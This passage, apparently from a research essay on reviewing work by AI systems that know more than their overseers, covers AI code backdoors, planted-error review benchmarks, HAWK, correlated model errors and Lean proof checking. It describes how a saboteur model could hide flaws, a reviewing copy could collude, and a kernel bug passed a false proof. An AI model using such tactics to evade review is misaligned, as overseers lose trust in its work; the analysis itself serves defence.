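The debate figure greatly overstates how well the judges did, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The other figures are low for different reasons. In the wargames, more capable deceivers did hardly any better than weak ones, so the low figure reflects how hard the game is for the overseer. In backdoor code, the deceiver's ability made a real difference.

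The gain came from more capable models being better at writing a backdoor that worked and left the program passing its normal tests. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to get past the reviewer than those from weaker ones. General ability helped models build backdoors but apparently not hide them, which is some evidence against the generality view. But these backdoors were simple, and people often found them obvious. Ability might help more with hiding a backdoor in a large program from a reviewer who is harder to fool.

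None of the games tests local superiority, but under the formula it would affect who wins, because the result depends only on the two sides' ratings in that game. A model with no lead in general ability but a 400-point lead in one game would beat its overseer ten times out of eleven. The fitted lines average over general ability, so they hide models that are unusually good at one thing.

A rating in the backdoor game also measures success at getting harmful code accepted, which differs from knowledge of programming. It is not known how much knowledge of cryptography would raise an author's rating in a game about encryption modules. If it has the same effect as general ability did, it should help most when the author builds something alone and a reviewer inspects it, and least when an equally able opponent can reply. Expertise in one narrow field could then decide the outcome of a code review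 but make little difference in a debate between the same parties.

### Specialists who receive wrong advice

The conditional view relies on specialist reviewers to cancel a local advantage. This works only if they use their own knowledge when an AI system gives them false information. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists do this. The 27 participants rated how likely cancer was in 50 mammograms, using a standard scale. With each image they saw a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

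| Radiologists | Right when the advice was right | Right when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct advice, the three groups were almost equally accurate. With wrong advice, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but were still wrong on more than half the images. The researchers had made up the ratings, so the advice didn't come from an AI with superior knowledge. It influenced the radiologists because it was labelled as AI advice and because the first ten answers were correct. A saboteur who does good work before planting a flaw, as the xz attacker did for over two years, gains the same kind of trust.

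The experiment probably overstates the danger in a normal clinic. Radiologists would soon stop trusting a system that is wrong on 12 of 40 images, and they may be more careful with real patients. But a radiologist who receives the system's advice at least has the evidence in view on the mammogram, whereas a reviewer of complicated code may have to search for the evidence.

Experience offered better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a later study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. On some scans, the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. The study is small, with just three readers at each level of experience.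 A false alarm may also be easier to resist than the false reassurance that sabotage requires, because the reader can look at the marked spot and see that nothing is there.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. Specialists can make the opposite mistake too. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, also mentions people who reject advice because it comes from an algorithm.

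The radiologists knew enough to rate most of the images correctly, so wrong advice mainly made them use less of what they knew. In the detection model, the advice lowered d but didn't change p. A cryptographer could lose part of her advantage in the same way if she reads the model's explanation of why its module is secure before she reads the module. The company could ask her to record her own verdict before she sees the explanation. Recchia and colleagues list delaying the AI's answer among the remedies that other researchers have proposed for confirmation bias, and its only drawback is that she loses the time the explanation would have saved her.

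## AI systems as reviewers

A company without a cryptographer could also have a second AI system review the module. Human specialists usually know one or two fields well, while a large language model has learned from text in nearly all of them. An author who knows more cryptography than anyone on the staff may still know no more than the reviewing model, in which case the author has no local superiority over the reviewers as a group.

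*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an AI reviewer's breadth of knowledge. A checker based on OpenAI's GPT-5, run on published AI papers, flagged one for describing a dataset as containing 30 million pairs of items, when the real number was about 0.3 million. The checker could not search the web, so it must have learned the right figure in training. A human reviewer would have had to know the dataset or look it up.

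In the detection model, broad knowledge raises p, the chance that a reviewer knows enough to recognise the flaw, but it doesn't necessarily raise d, the chance that the reviewer then notices it. Experiments with planted errors measure the combined effect of p and d.

### A hundred errors in psychology papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The errors ranged from statistical mistakes to unjustified claims about cause and effect. The AI systems found nearly all of the first set, so he made later errors subtler, partly by deleting text instead of altering it.

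The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Together, the systems found 93. Running the same model three times turned up nothing new, so the gain came from using different systems. Human reviewers in the medical trials found about a quarter to a third of the errors, but they reviewed different papers with different errors, so the figures do not show how much better the AI systems are.

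The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with their disclosures about registering the study in advance. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported the one that worked.

An omission is hard to notice because everything left on the page may be true. The reviewer has to know what should be there and think to look for it. Omissions also suit a saboteur because honest authors often forget things, which makes a missing safeguard deniable. A company could give the reviewer a list of what the work must contain, though somebody has to know enough to write it.

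Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about seven for each planted error it found. Some of the other comments may have been about real faults in the original papers, and some were probably wrong. He also relied on an AI judge to match comments to errors and checked only some of its decisions by hand.

### Eight fields, and errors chosen to be hard

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top score for AI reviewers was almost the same in eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and particle physics. The best reviewer found 71.6% of the errors planted in the papers. It combined GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview, a program that has the model read a paper one passage at a time and keep a running summary of definitions and claims. On its own, GPT-5.5 read the whole paper at once and found 59.8%.

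The best reviewer found 85% of errors in experimental design or analysis and 83% of false claims, but only 47% of small changes to formulas and numbers. A reader can catch many of these changes by looking at a single equation, but they are easy to miss, like the impossible percentages in the heart-failure report.

An AI model wrote these errors, and some may not have been errors. When the researchers examined 40 by hand, they judged 33 to be valid errors, two to be harmless and five to be ambiguous. The doubtful cases were mostly altered numbers and claims about data, so the true detection rate for those types of error may be higher.

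In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite parts of machine-learning papers so that one of the main claims no longer held. To keep only hard errors, they discarded an error if the model that wrote it rated it too easy or if a fresh copy of that model could find it. This left 713 altered papers with one error each. GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten suspect passages.

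Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 145 errors in conference papers. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when a one-sentence instruction to check claims against the evidence was added. Asking human programmers to look for security problems had a similar effect, so AI reviewers, like human ones, seem to overlook problems they could have found.

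These two models also scored papers far too high, with averages for different groups of papers ranging from 7.0 to 8.1 out of ten, even for papers that human reviewers had scored at 3.4. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway. Attributing a paper to a famous university changed neither the scores nor the detection rate. An author's reputation, which helped in several of the historical cases, might therefore influence an AI reviewer less.

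### Why the detection rates differ so much

Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, report a best detection rate of only 27% on 115 papers, each with one planted error of logic. Their system is much smaller than GPT-5.5, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). But size is only part of the explanation for the low rate, because review systems built on a model with 397 billion parameters found just 15% to 21% of the same errors.

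The task and the scoring also made detection harder. Each system had to write a complete review, with a summary, strengths and weaknesses, and an error counted as found only if it appeared among the weaknesses. Fang and colleagues found that their system sometimes recorded an error in its notes and then left it out of the review. A reviewer that lists every possible problem is much more likely to name the planted error.

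| Study | Best result | What counted as finding an error |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 71% (GPT-5.5) | Any comment that matched it |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 72% (GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview) | A comment that quoted the passage and explained the error |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 60% (GPT-5) | An entry in a list of objective mistakes |
| Xi and colleagues | 39% (GPT-5) | One of up to ten suspect passages |
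| Fang and colleagues | 27% (8-billion-parameter model) | A weakness named in a full review |
| Alharbi | 22% (average of two older models, told to verify) | A comment giving the error's place and nature |

The scoring rule alone can change an AI reviewer's measured detection rate severalfold. In the test by Xi and colleagues, GPT-5 found 39.1% of errors with ten guesses, 19.2% with three and 9.0% with one, on the same papers each time.

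The lower rates may be a better guide to sabotage, since a saboteur would probably plant one flaw in otherwise sound work. But a company can ask for a long list of specific problems instead of a balanced review. It can also use one of several models released since these tests that are stronger than any in the table.

### Sorting real objections from false ones

A long list of objections is useful only if somebody can tell which ones are right. Bianchi and colleagues provide a rare measurement of how often an AI checker's objections are correct. Their checker used one GPT-5 model to find mistakes and another to remove false alarms. The researchers examined 316 of the problems it reported in 60 published papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%), which leaves about one false alarm per paper.

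The checker reported only mistakes with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. Broader reviews seem to produce more disputed comments. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online, and users voted for 407 of its comments and against 283. An AI judge classed 109 of the rejected comments as false alarms and 63 as correct points that the author had dismissed. Only 2.5% of comments received a vote, so these figures are weak evidence about the rest.

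A reviewer's correct objections can also help a saboteur. Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported at least one mistake in 2,481 of 2,500 published papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper, most of them minor. If nearly every honest paper contains mistakes, finding one is almost no evidence of the author's intentions, so a saboteur can easily claim that a planted flaw was an accident.

### A signature scheme that specialists had reviewed for two years

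Planted errors test whether a reviewer can find mistakes the experimenter already knows about. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK that no specialist had known about. HAWK is a method for making digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. It was a candidate for a new American standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

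HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had proved that an efficient way to find a certain kind of symmetry in a lattice would make an attack possible, but they had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that an attacker could find. The model found one, which reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had intended.

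The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. One researcher supervised it, mostly by advising on how to organise ideas and which software to use. This researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography, and so would have been a generalist reviewer of HAWK, but with the model's help found what the specialists had missed.

Wetmore (2026), writing for the security company Entrust, reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that HAWK's designers withdrew it, and argues that the evaluation process worked as it should. That is fair, since public review is meant to find such weaknesses before anyone relies on a scheme. But reviewers had not found this one in the two years of review before July, and a company that trusted HAWK because experts had examined it would have been wrong about its strength.

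The HAWK case shows that a model can supply knowledge that a whole community of specialists lacks. It does not show that AI reviewers can catch sabotage, because HAWK's designers were honest as far as anyone knows. Knowledge that specialists lack would also help a dishonest author. If a model is the first to discover that a scheme is weak, it could recommend the scheme to a company instead of reporting the weakness, and human specialists would not know of any reason to object.

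A company would then need another model with similar abilities, and some probably exist. The Hacker News (2026) describes a test of 191 code-breaking tasks in which five models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between six and twelve of the full-strength ones.

The HAWK attack required more than knowledge. One copy of the model rejected the central idea as infeasible before another made it work. In a related project on AES, the most widely used encryption method of its kind, the model first answered that improving on existing attacks was impossible. It found a better attack, on a deliberately weakened version of AES, only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new. An AI reviewer that reads a module once, for 30 cents, may miss a flaw that the same model could find in 60 hours.

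Checking the model's claims was harder for AES than for HAWK. People could run the HAWK attack and see that it worked, but the AES attack would take far too long to run. The model found the AES attack in a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. An AI reviewer that is more capable than the staff in a narrow area can therefore leave them with much the same problem they started with, because they have to decide whether to believe an objection they do not understand.

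### Old flaws in widely used software

Cryptonewz's *Anthropic's Mythos AI could have major implications for DeFi* (2026) reports that by April, Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Several had been hidden for a long time in the operating system OpenBSD, the video software FFmpeg, and core parts of Linux.

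Some of the flaws were in cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use to encrypt data. According to Anthropic, programmers had made mistakes in writing the code, but the underlying mathematics was sound. A module like the one in the encryption example could have a flaw in its code or in its mathematics, and Mythos Preview has now found both kinds.

This work has no detection rate because nobody knows how many flaws remain. Finding thousands could mean the model finds nearly everything, or that the software contains tens of thousands. It is also unclear how many of the flaws human experts would have found by spending as long on the same code.

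These discoveries make it harder for a saboteur to keep a flaw hidden for long. Human teams rarely have time to reread a module they have approved. An AI system can easily reread old code whenever a better model appears, so a flaw planted in 2026 also has to get past the reviewers of later years. Those later reviews help little if the flaw does its damage within a week.

### Errors that models share

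AI reviewers can share blind spots too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Wrong answers picked at random would have matched a third of the time.

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Faulty questions may explain some of this, since good models would all be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is wrong. To the extent that the similarity is real, a company that buys a second leading model for an independent opinion is less likely to get one.

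*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions out of more than 12,000 that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. Newer models would probably get many of them right, but tests of reviewers show similar shared failures. If the eleven systems in Litvak's main results had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a particular error would have been about one in 6,500. All eleven missed the same seven out of 100. In the formula for reviewers with the same gap, those seven belong to the part that doesn't change with the number of reviewers.

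Combining different models still helps. Nguyen and colleagues found that six models together caught 83.3% of the errors, compared with 71.6% for the best single model. Humans and AI systems differed even more in what they noticed. On an average paper, both commented on about seven of the same paragraphs, while only the AI systems raised about 15 points and only the human reviewers raised about nine. Humans wrote 80% of the comments on broad matters such as whether the work was new, and the AI systems wrote most of those on technical details.

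Most of these planted errors were not designed to mislead an AI reviewer. Nguyen and colleagues warn that errors written by a model may be easy for models to detect, which would inflate the detection rates. The errors in *FLAWS* are closer to what an adversary would plant because one AI reviewer had already missed them, and even GPT-5 found fewer than half.

### Judging which research is worth doing

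A researcher can also do damage without making an error, by steering a project towards work that will produce nothing useful. To catch this, a reviewer has to judge which ideas are promising. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can make this judgement for AI safety research. They asked experienced researchers to rate proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and rate the proposals again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

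The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for random guessing. Almost all the models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, scored so close to 50% that they may have done no better than chance.

With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. The answers counted as right are also just the researchers' opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only an estimated 53% of the time. So human specialists might also miss a deliberately poor choice of project, and its author could defend it as a difference of opinion.

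Broad knowledge does not seem to help AI reviewers much in judging research proposals. GPT-5.5 can find most of the planted errors in papers from eight fields, but Baig and colleagues found that models that did very well on other tests could barely tell which of two proposals was better. An AI reviewer may therefore remove a saboteur's advantage in cryptography but leave many opportunities to sabotage decisions about what to study.

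### When the reviewer is a copy of the author

The cheapest reviewer for a model's work is often another copy of the same model. The copy has the same expertise in cryptography as the author, so the author has no advantage over it in that field. The copy should be able to understand any weakness in the module that the author understands.

In the filtering step of *FLAWS*, Xi and colleagues gave the altered papers to fresh copies of the models that had written the errors, and told each copy that somebody had broken one of the paper's claims. GPT-5 found 53% of its own errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 47%, not counting those that the models had already rejected as too easy. The copies missed about half even though they knew as much as the models that wrote the errors, so equal knowledge is not enough to catch errors reliably. A reviewer still has to search for a flaw whose location the writer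 already knows.

The models also did not seem especially bad at finding their own errors. In the main test, GPT-5 found 31% of the GPT-5 errors that had survived the filter, and the best other model found 28% of them. This is surprising because Xi and colleagues had kept only errors that a copy of GPT-5 had missed. Some of the copy's misses must have been due to chance, although the main test also counted detections more generously.

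All these reviewers were trying to find the errors. But if a model is trying to sabotage a module, a copy of that model assigned to review it may share the same aim. The copies would not need to communicate, since the same training could have given both of them that aim. The reviewing copy would then recognise the flaw and approve the module anyway. A human saboteur would have to bribe or persuade a colleague to get the same help.

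A copy might also miss something odd about the author because it has the same oddity. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's internal activity. The researchers gave one model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on submarines, then built an oracle from each. Each oracle tended to miss its own fixation and catch the other. Reading a model's internal activity is very different from reviewing its code, but the result is a reason not to rely on a copy to judge the author's motives.

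Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used models to grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company. Shared mistakes could explain this without any loyalty between models, because a grader that makes the same mistake as the author will mark it as correct. This matters more for honest errors than for sabotage, because a model that can recognize a flaw well enough to plant it should also recognize it when a copy of that model reviews the work.

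A model from another company is less likely to share the author's aims, but it may know less cryptography, which would again leave the author more expert than its reviewer. The company can use both this model and a copy of the author, as long as it treats their answers differently. If the copy objects and can demonstrate the problem, as Mythos Preview did with HAWK, the objection is useful whatever the copy's motives are. But its approval of the module is worth little until the company has some other reason to trust the model.

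The company could plant flaws of its own to measure how well the copy finds them. But a dishonest copy that could tell the planted flaws from the author's could report only the planted ones, so the test would not show whether the copy reports everything it finds.

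## Checks that do not need the author's expertise

A company that can trust neither the author nor the reviewer can sometimes ask for work in a form that makes trust unnecessary. Many tasks are much harder to do than to check. Someone who could not solve a difficult sudoku can still confirm that every row, column and box of a finished one contains each digit once. Where a field has a check like this, an author gains little by knowing more than the checker.

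### A proof of 17 million lines

The largest example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the points where a certain function equals zero all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The positions of these points determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments, rather than as an ordinary paper.

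At five seconds a line, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need 12 years to read the proof. Even Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before mastering the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that no human understood it yet. But the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct the next day.

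They could do this because Lean splits the work between two programs, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains. A large program translates what the author wrote, including shortcuts, into elementary steps. A small one, the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, if earlier steps establish A and "if A, then B", the author may conclude B. The kernel checks this by comparing symbols to see whether the two A's match, which doesn't require understanding what A means or why the author wanted B.

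The kernel checks every step, so it catches a false step even in a very long argument. This avoids the obfuscated-arguments problem, where the judge could check only a few of a thousand claims. Human referees do much worse on long proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka reports that after four years a panel of twelve referees was "99% sure" it was correct. Hales then organised a computer check, which took until 2014, largely because people had to translate the proof into a form a computer could read, a step Alpöge's proof did not need.

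### What people still have to check

A week before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean". Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile, meaning Lean accepts it without errors? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a fault in Lean? The communities answer all four in their joint statement, reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026).

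The statement of the theorem matters most, because a computer will certify a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Mathlib already contained a one-line version of the Riemann hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described 20 months earlier. In words, if Riemann's zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Alpöge did not write this line, so he could not have worded it to make the proof easier.

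One line can depend on many definitions. If somebody had defined the zeta function as always equal to 1, it would never be zero, so the Riemann hypothesis would hold trivially and Lean's kernel would accept a very short proof. The statement also has to exclude s = 1 because of how the function is defined in Lean, which requires it to have a value there, although it has none in ordinary mathematics. Experts in Lean and in number theory had checked the statement carefully. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT also tested whether he could use the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This would probably have failed if a definition had been wrong.

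People also need to check the axioms, the statements that a proof assumes. An author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one step. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and Sutherland found only the three that Lean users normally accept.

To make sure that the code proved Mathlib's statement and not a lookalike, the community put the statement in a separate file that used none of Alpöge's code. Two independent tools then compared that statement with the theorem he had proved.

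These checks don't get harder as the proof grows, because the statement, its definitions and the list of axioms are the same whether the proof has ten lines or 17 million. In ordinary code review, by contrast, every added line is another place for a flaw. A longer proof does take more computer time, but not much. One independent checker took about 28 minutes and another took just over three minutes.

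The check still required enough expertise to understand the question, but thousands of mathematicians have that, whereas nobody had found the answer in 167 years. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* is nearly right that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. The exception is a misstated theorem, which would also have passed every checker because they would all have received the same wrong statement.

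### A false proof that passed

Lean's kernel has had bugs, and one of them let a false proof through four months earlier. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about number sequences. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited a missing check in the kernel. Lean's developers fixed the bug within about an hour of receiving a report on 28 July, according to the account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to Lean's release note in Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to get any theorem accepted.

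A second checker did not give full protection. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker in another programming language, because of a different bug there. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its programmers had copied that part of the design. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one implementation is unlikely to be in another. That is a good reason to expect a second checker to catch accidental errors, but an adversary can look for a separate bug in each checker and build one proof that exploits them all.

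The communities therefore used several up-to-date checkers on the Riemann proof. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming ordinary set theory is sound. The checkers ran on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute any code. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

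An author who wants to pass off a false proof therefore needs to know more about the proof checker than its developers do, and knowing more number theory won't help. This advantage is still narrow, but it is easier to lose, because the same few programs check everybody's proofs and a company or university can draw on the work of every specialist who has looked for bugs in them.

### The explanation beside the proof

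A certificate for a theorem does not verify the author's other claims about it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true statement with a wrong proof and asked for that proof in Lean. The wrong proof claimed that x³ − x² − x + 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², which fails at x = 0, where the two sides are 1 and −1. The model returned a correct Lean proof using the right factors. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the original argument would have been mistaken.

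They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the written paper needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version needs five, so it is weaker. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution and that the problem is unlikely to be fatal.

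Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, but a dishonest author could put a false intermediate claim into a paper whose main theorem is certified, and an engineer might rely on that claim. The engineer can avoid this risk by using only what appears in the formal statement.

### Invented patients

A clinical trial has no equivalent of the kernel, because its conclusion depends on what happened to particular people. Outsiders can still test whether the reported numbers look like the results of a real trial, and can test much more with the individual records.

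John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020, and published his findings in 2021. He had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient for 153 of the trials, and only the summaries in the manuscript for the rest. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought false data had ruined it completely.

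| What Carlisle could see | Trials | False data found | Judged "zombie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual patient records | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Summaries only | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

If false data were equally common in both groups, he found only about one case in 27 from the summaries. But the trials with records probably contained more false data, because at first the journal asked for records mainly when it already had doubts. The 44% is also one man's judgement, and some of what he counted, such as wrong calculations, could have been honest error. Still, selection alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, and a reviewer needs no training in anaesthesia to notice that a block of rows in a spreadsheet repeats the block above.

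Individual patient records help because they are much harder to invent than an average. A forger who makes up a mean age of 54 needs only one plausible number, but making up 30 measurements for each of 200 patients takes 6,000 numbers that fit together as real ones do. For example, heavier patients should tend to be taller, and blood pressure should vary from one reading to the next by about the usual amount.

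Reviewers can sometimes detect invented data from summary statistics alone. Suppose a trial assigns 100 patients at random to two groups of 50, and their ages have a standard deviation of 10 years. Chance alone should make the groups' average ages differ by about two years. A difference below 0.1 years would occur about 4% of the time, which is unremarkable in one trial. The probability of it occurring in all of five separate trials by the same author is 0.04⁵, or about one in ten million. People who invent data tend to make the groups too similar, perhaps because they think randomisation does that.

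In 2012, Carlisle used this kind of reasoning on 168 trials by the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii and found patterns that chance could hardly have produced. Investigators later concluded that Fujii had fabricated data in 172 papers. Peter Kranke and two colleagues had pointed out in 2000 that his results were "incredibly nice". As with NIST's random-number generator, nobody with authority acted on the early warning, and Fujii went on publishing for another decade.

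A strange pattern doesn't show what caused it. In 2017, Carlisle applied his method to more than 5,000 published trials, and it flagged a large Spanish study of the Mediterranean diet, among others. Nobody had invented data, but the study's researchers found that some participants had not been assigned individually at random, so they withdrew the paper and published a corrected version. Multiplying the probabilities of measurements within one trial as if they were independent also exaggerates the case against the author, because those measurements are related.

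### Repeated images

Many biology papers rest on photographs of gels or cells, which outsiders can also compare. Elisabeth Bik, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang reported in 2016 on 20,621 papers from 40 journals, all of which Bik had searched by eye for images that appeared twice under different labels, sometimes rotated or partly altered. The team found problems in 3.8% of the papers and judged that at least half of those showed signs of deliberate manipulation. Like finding Schön's repeated graphs, the search took patience more than knowledge of the subject.

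Both methods catch forgers who copy or who are bad at imitating chance. They miss an image that appears only once with a false label, and a genuine dataset in which someone has switched a few patients from one group to the other, because nearly every number in it is real. A competent statistician could simulate a whole trial with the right averages, correlations and random noise, and an AI model could do it in minutes. No test of the numbers alone will expose a good enough simulation, so someone has to ask the hospital whether the patients exist.

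### What passing a test shows

A reviewer can check software by running it. A test compares what the program does with what it should do, and a single failure proves that something is wrong. Passing proves much less, because testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the paths a program might take, according to *Formal CHERI* (2022), a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge. For example, a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years.

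Testers therefore sample. If a program passes a million randomly chosen tests, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than three inputs in a million, since a program with that failure rate would pass them all only about 5% of the time. This works very well for ordinary mistakes. But suppose a saboteur makes the program misbehave on one particular 64-bit number. The chance that a million random tests include that number is about one in 18 trillion. The measured failure rate describes ordinary use, so it doesn't limit how often the saboteur, who knows the number, can make the program fail.

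A test known in advance can be worse at catching deception than a random one. Yee and Wagner planted a flaw in Pvote that was meant to survive the usual pre-election trial, and Volkswagen's software recognised the official emissions test. Surprise tests and long observation in normal use make cheating harder, and sometimes an attacker is unlucky, as when the xz backdoor slowed down logins.

For some properties, engineers can replace sampling with proof. Light Blue Touchpaper describes a computer-checked proof that the design of a new processor, Morello, has certain security properties. The designers wanted the proof before production because a flaw in the design would be in every chip made from it and would probably be impossible to repair.

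People then have to confirm that the proof applies to what they use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes software that lets a customer verify which AI model produced a reply. The customer's computer checks a proof in about 17 seconds, and the customer does not have to run the model or trust the company that did. The security argument exists in a paper, in Lean and in the working code, but Anthropic does not promise that the three agree, so someone has to compare them by hand. Producing the proofs takes roughly 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally. Customers still cannot tell from the proof whether the reply is true.

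The same limit applies to the encryption module. A proof that the code follows its specification would rule out programming tricks like those in the Underhanded C Contest, but it would not help if the specification were bad. An implementation of Dual_EC_DRBG proved to match its specification would still have let anyone with the secret predict its output.

### Removing a flaw without finding it

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains certain kinds of model can plant a flaw that no feasible inspection will detect. But Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan reported in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a user can sometimes remove such a flaw without knowing whether it is there.

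In a simple example, a program is supposed to multiply whole numbers by a fixed number that the user does not know. It works on nearly all inputs, but its author has made it give a wrong answer for 5,000. To find the correct answer for 5,000, the user picks a random number, say 81,236, and enters both that number and its sum with 5,000, which is 86,236. The program returns 568,652 and 603,652. Subtracting the first from the second gives 35,000, the correct answer, without ever entering 5,000 into the program.

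The method works because the user knows that the true answer for a sum equals the sum of the true answers. If the random number comes from a wide enough range, each of the two questions is effectively a random input. Suppose the program is wrong on 1% of inputs. Each question then has about a 1% chance of hitting one of those inputs, so the combined answer is wrong at most about 2% of the time. Doing this three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error to about 0.1%. The author cannot defeat the method by choosing which inputs the program gets wrong, because the user picks the random number afterwards.

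Goldwasser and her colleagues prove more careful versions for linear functions and polynomials, where the data are noisy and the numbers are not whole. They also show that when a function is made up mostly of a few simple repeating patterns, the user can recover those patterns by querying the suspect model and build a clean replacement. In every case the user needs only the model's outputs, not access to its internals.

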